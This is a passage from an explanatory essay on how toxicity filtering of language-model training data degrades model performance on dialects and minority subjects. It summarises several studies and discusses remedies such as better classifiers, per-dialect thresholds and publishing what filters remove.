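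The effect on dialects also depends on how flagged text is treated. With loss masking, the model could still learn to understand the weaver's speech but would get less practice at writing it. That may be acceptable for a chatbot. Deas and colleagues cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that answered in White-aligned English, though they also wanted to be understood when they wrote in their own dialect. Marking is riskier because, if a biased classifier decides which sentences get a "bad" token, the model learns to connect the dialect with that label and picks up the classifier's bias. An IF-Guide-style penalty on such sentences would go further and train the model directly against using the dialect.

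### What filtered models predict badly

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4 after discarding pages that Perspective scored above a toxicity threshold. The strictest threshold, 0.05, kept only 22% of the pages. It reduced toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts from 0.44 to 0.17, but made the model about as bad at predicting C4 text as a model a third of its size trained on unfiltered text. The smaller training set may account for some of that loss.

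Filtering raised the model's loss more on text associated with some groups than with others. Before filtering, its loss was nearly the same on Wikipedia sentences about male actors (3.412) and female actors (3.414), but it rose more on the sentences about women. The loss started lower on text about Hispanic Americans (3.46) than on text about European Americans (3.68), but filtering raised it more on text about Hispanic Americans than on text about any other ethnic group. It was already higher on tweets in African American English (5.53) than on White-aligned tweets (4.77), and filtering widened that gap.

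Loss can also hide bias, as Welbl and colleagues show for a filter that screens a model's output. If the filter accepts at least a share ε of the model's texts, it can't raise the loss per token on a text of n tokens by more than

−(1/n) · ln ε

Suppose the filter rejects 99% of texts about female actors. The loss per token on a 100-token text then rises by at most 0.046. Few people would notice that in a table of results, even though the model hardly ever mentions these women. So a small gap in loss isn't evidence of fairness, though a large one does suggest bias.

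Toxicity scores can mislead in the other direction. When the strictly filtered model continued tweets, Perspective rated its continuations as toxic more often after African American English (a toxicity probability of 0.22) than after White-aligned English (0.14). Human raters saw no clear difference. Of all continuations Perspective scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". A developer who judged the model by Perspective alone might filter even more text about gay people.

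Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found larger effects, but they tested corrections to a finished model, GPT-2, rather than filtered pretraining text. Their methods included steering and further training on harmless comments. One kind of steering raised perplexity 2.1-fold on harmless White-aligned tweets and 4.3-fold on harmless tweets that mentioned a minority, which correspond to increases in loss of about 0.7 and 1.5. In a test of another kind, the model's perplexity on African American English was about three times its perplexity on White-aligned English before steering, and almost 400 times under strong steering.

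Human judges also found that all of the corrected models tended to change the subject when a prompt was in African American English. Xu and colleagues blame the training labels, since every method learned what to avoid from the same labelled comments. They expect that speakers of the dialect would have to switch to White-aligned English to get good answers. Their findings weaken the case for leaving toxic text in the training data and correcting the model afterwards, at least where the correction relies on a biased classifier.

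These results are better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size in today's models, which are far larger, train on far more text, and learn much of their behaviour after pretraining. The audits by Lucy, Deas and Stranisci and their colleagues examined filters and corpora but did not train models on the filtered text. Welbl and colleagues did not train a model with only the flagged sentences removed. No one has yet measured how much of the loss on dialect and minority subjects a span filter would prevent.

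### Better classifiers, separate thresholds and published removals

Dropping the word list is the easiest improvement. Dodge and colleagues advise against blocklists altogether, and the list was the only filter in the 2026 audit that flagged all three groups at high rates. FLUX's developers have already dropped it. But the usual replacement is a toxicity classifier, and classifiers have the dialect bias that Sap and colleagues measured. The 2026 audit didn't test for this bias.

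A classifier that uses context should make fewer of these mistakes, because it could account for a word appearing in a friendly exchange or in an article about marriage law. A token classifier that takes a whole page as input can do this and still cut only a phrase. In the labelling experiment, telling raters the dialect removed about a fifth of the "offensive" ratings, which suggests that context gives a worthwhile but limited improvement. The page also doesn't always show who is speaking.

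Researchers have tried to remove the bias during training as well. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) uses adversarial training, which penalises the classifier if a second model can work out the dialect from its internal states. This is meant to help even when the labels are biased. *Not Safe for All* (2026), on safety filters for image generators, compares two other methods. One trains on equal amounts of text from six varieties of English, which its authors consider impractical for dialects with little labelled text. The other sorts the examples into 12 groups, one for each combination of dialect and label, and minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

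minimise max(L₁, L₂, …, L₁₂)

Ordinary training minimises average loss, so a classifier can do well overall while failing on a small group. The worst-group method prevents this, but it needs some correctly labelled examples in every dialect. If annotators have labelled harmless tweets as abuse, the method will make the classifier learn those mistakes more thoroughly.

Developers could also set a separate threshold for each dialect, so that the filter wrongly flags the same share of harmless text in all of them. In the worked example, raising the threshold for the second dialect until its error rate fell to 1.5% would remove the disparity under every rule in the table. But the filter must first identify the dialect, and the usual tool for that was wrong about most of the C4 pages it labeled with the highest confidence. A higher threshold also lets through more real abuse in that dialect. Separate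 thresholds may achieve little with a classifier like Dolma's, whose scores are mostly close to 0 or 1, because a harmless sentence that scores 0.99 would still be flagged at any reasonable threshold. They look like a stopgap for developers who have a good dialect detector and a classifier with well-spread scores.

People outside a company can find its filter's mistakes only if the company publishes what the filter removed, though publishing doesn't correct the mistakes by itself. Dodge and colleagues could measure C4's losses only because they rebuilt the corpus without the blocklist. They released that version, which takes up 380 gigabytes compared with 305 for the standard one, so storage is a small obstacle. Stranisci and colleagues propose that developers take the more modest step of publishing each word list along with how often it flags text about different groups. The denominator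 for those rates should be all the text about a group, which it wasn't in their own audit.

Few developers do either. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that recent ones tend to describe their filters vaguely or not at all. Companies have some good reasons for caution, since publishing everything a filter rejected would expose abuse, private data and perhaps dangerous instructions. A developer who cuts spans could avoid most of this by publishing only the address of each page, the position of each cut and the classifier's score. Outsiders could then look up a sample of the cuts in Common Crawl and check whether the filter had removed threats or harmless text such as a weaver's memories.
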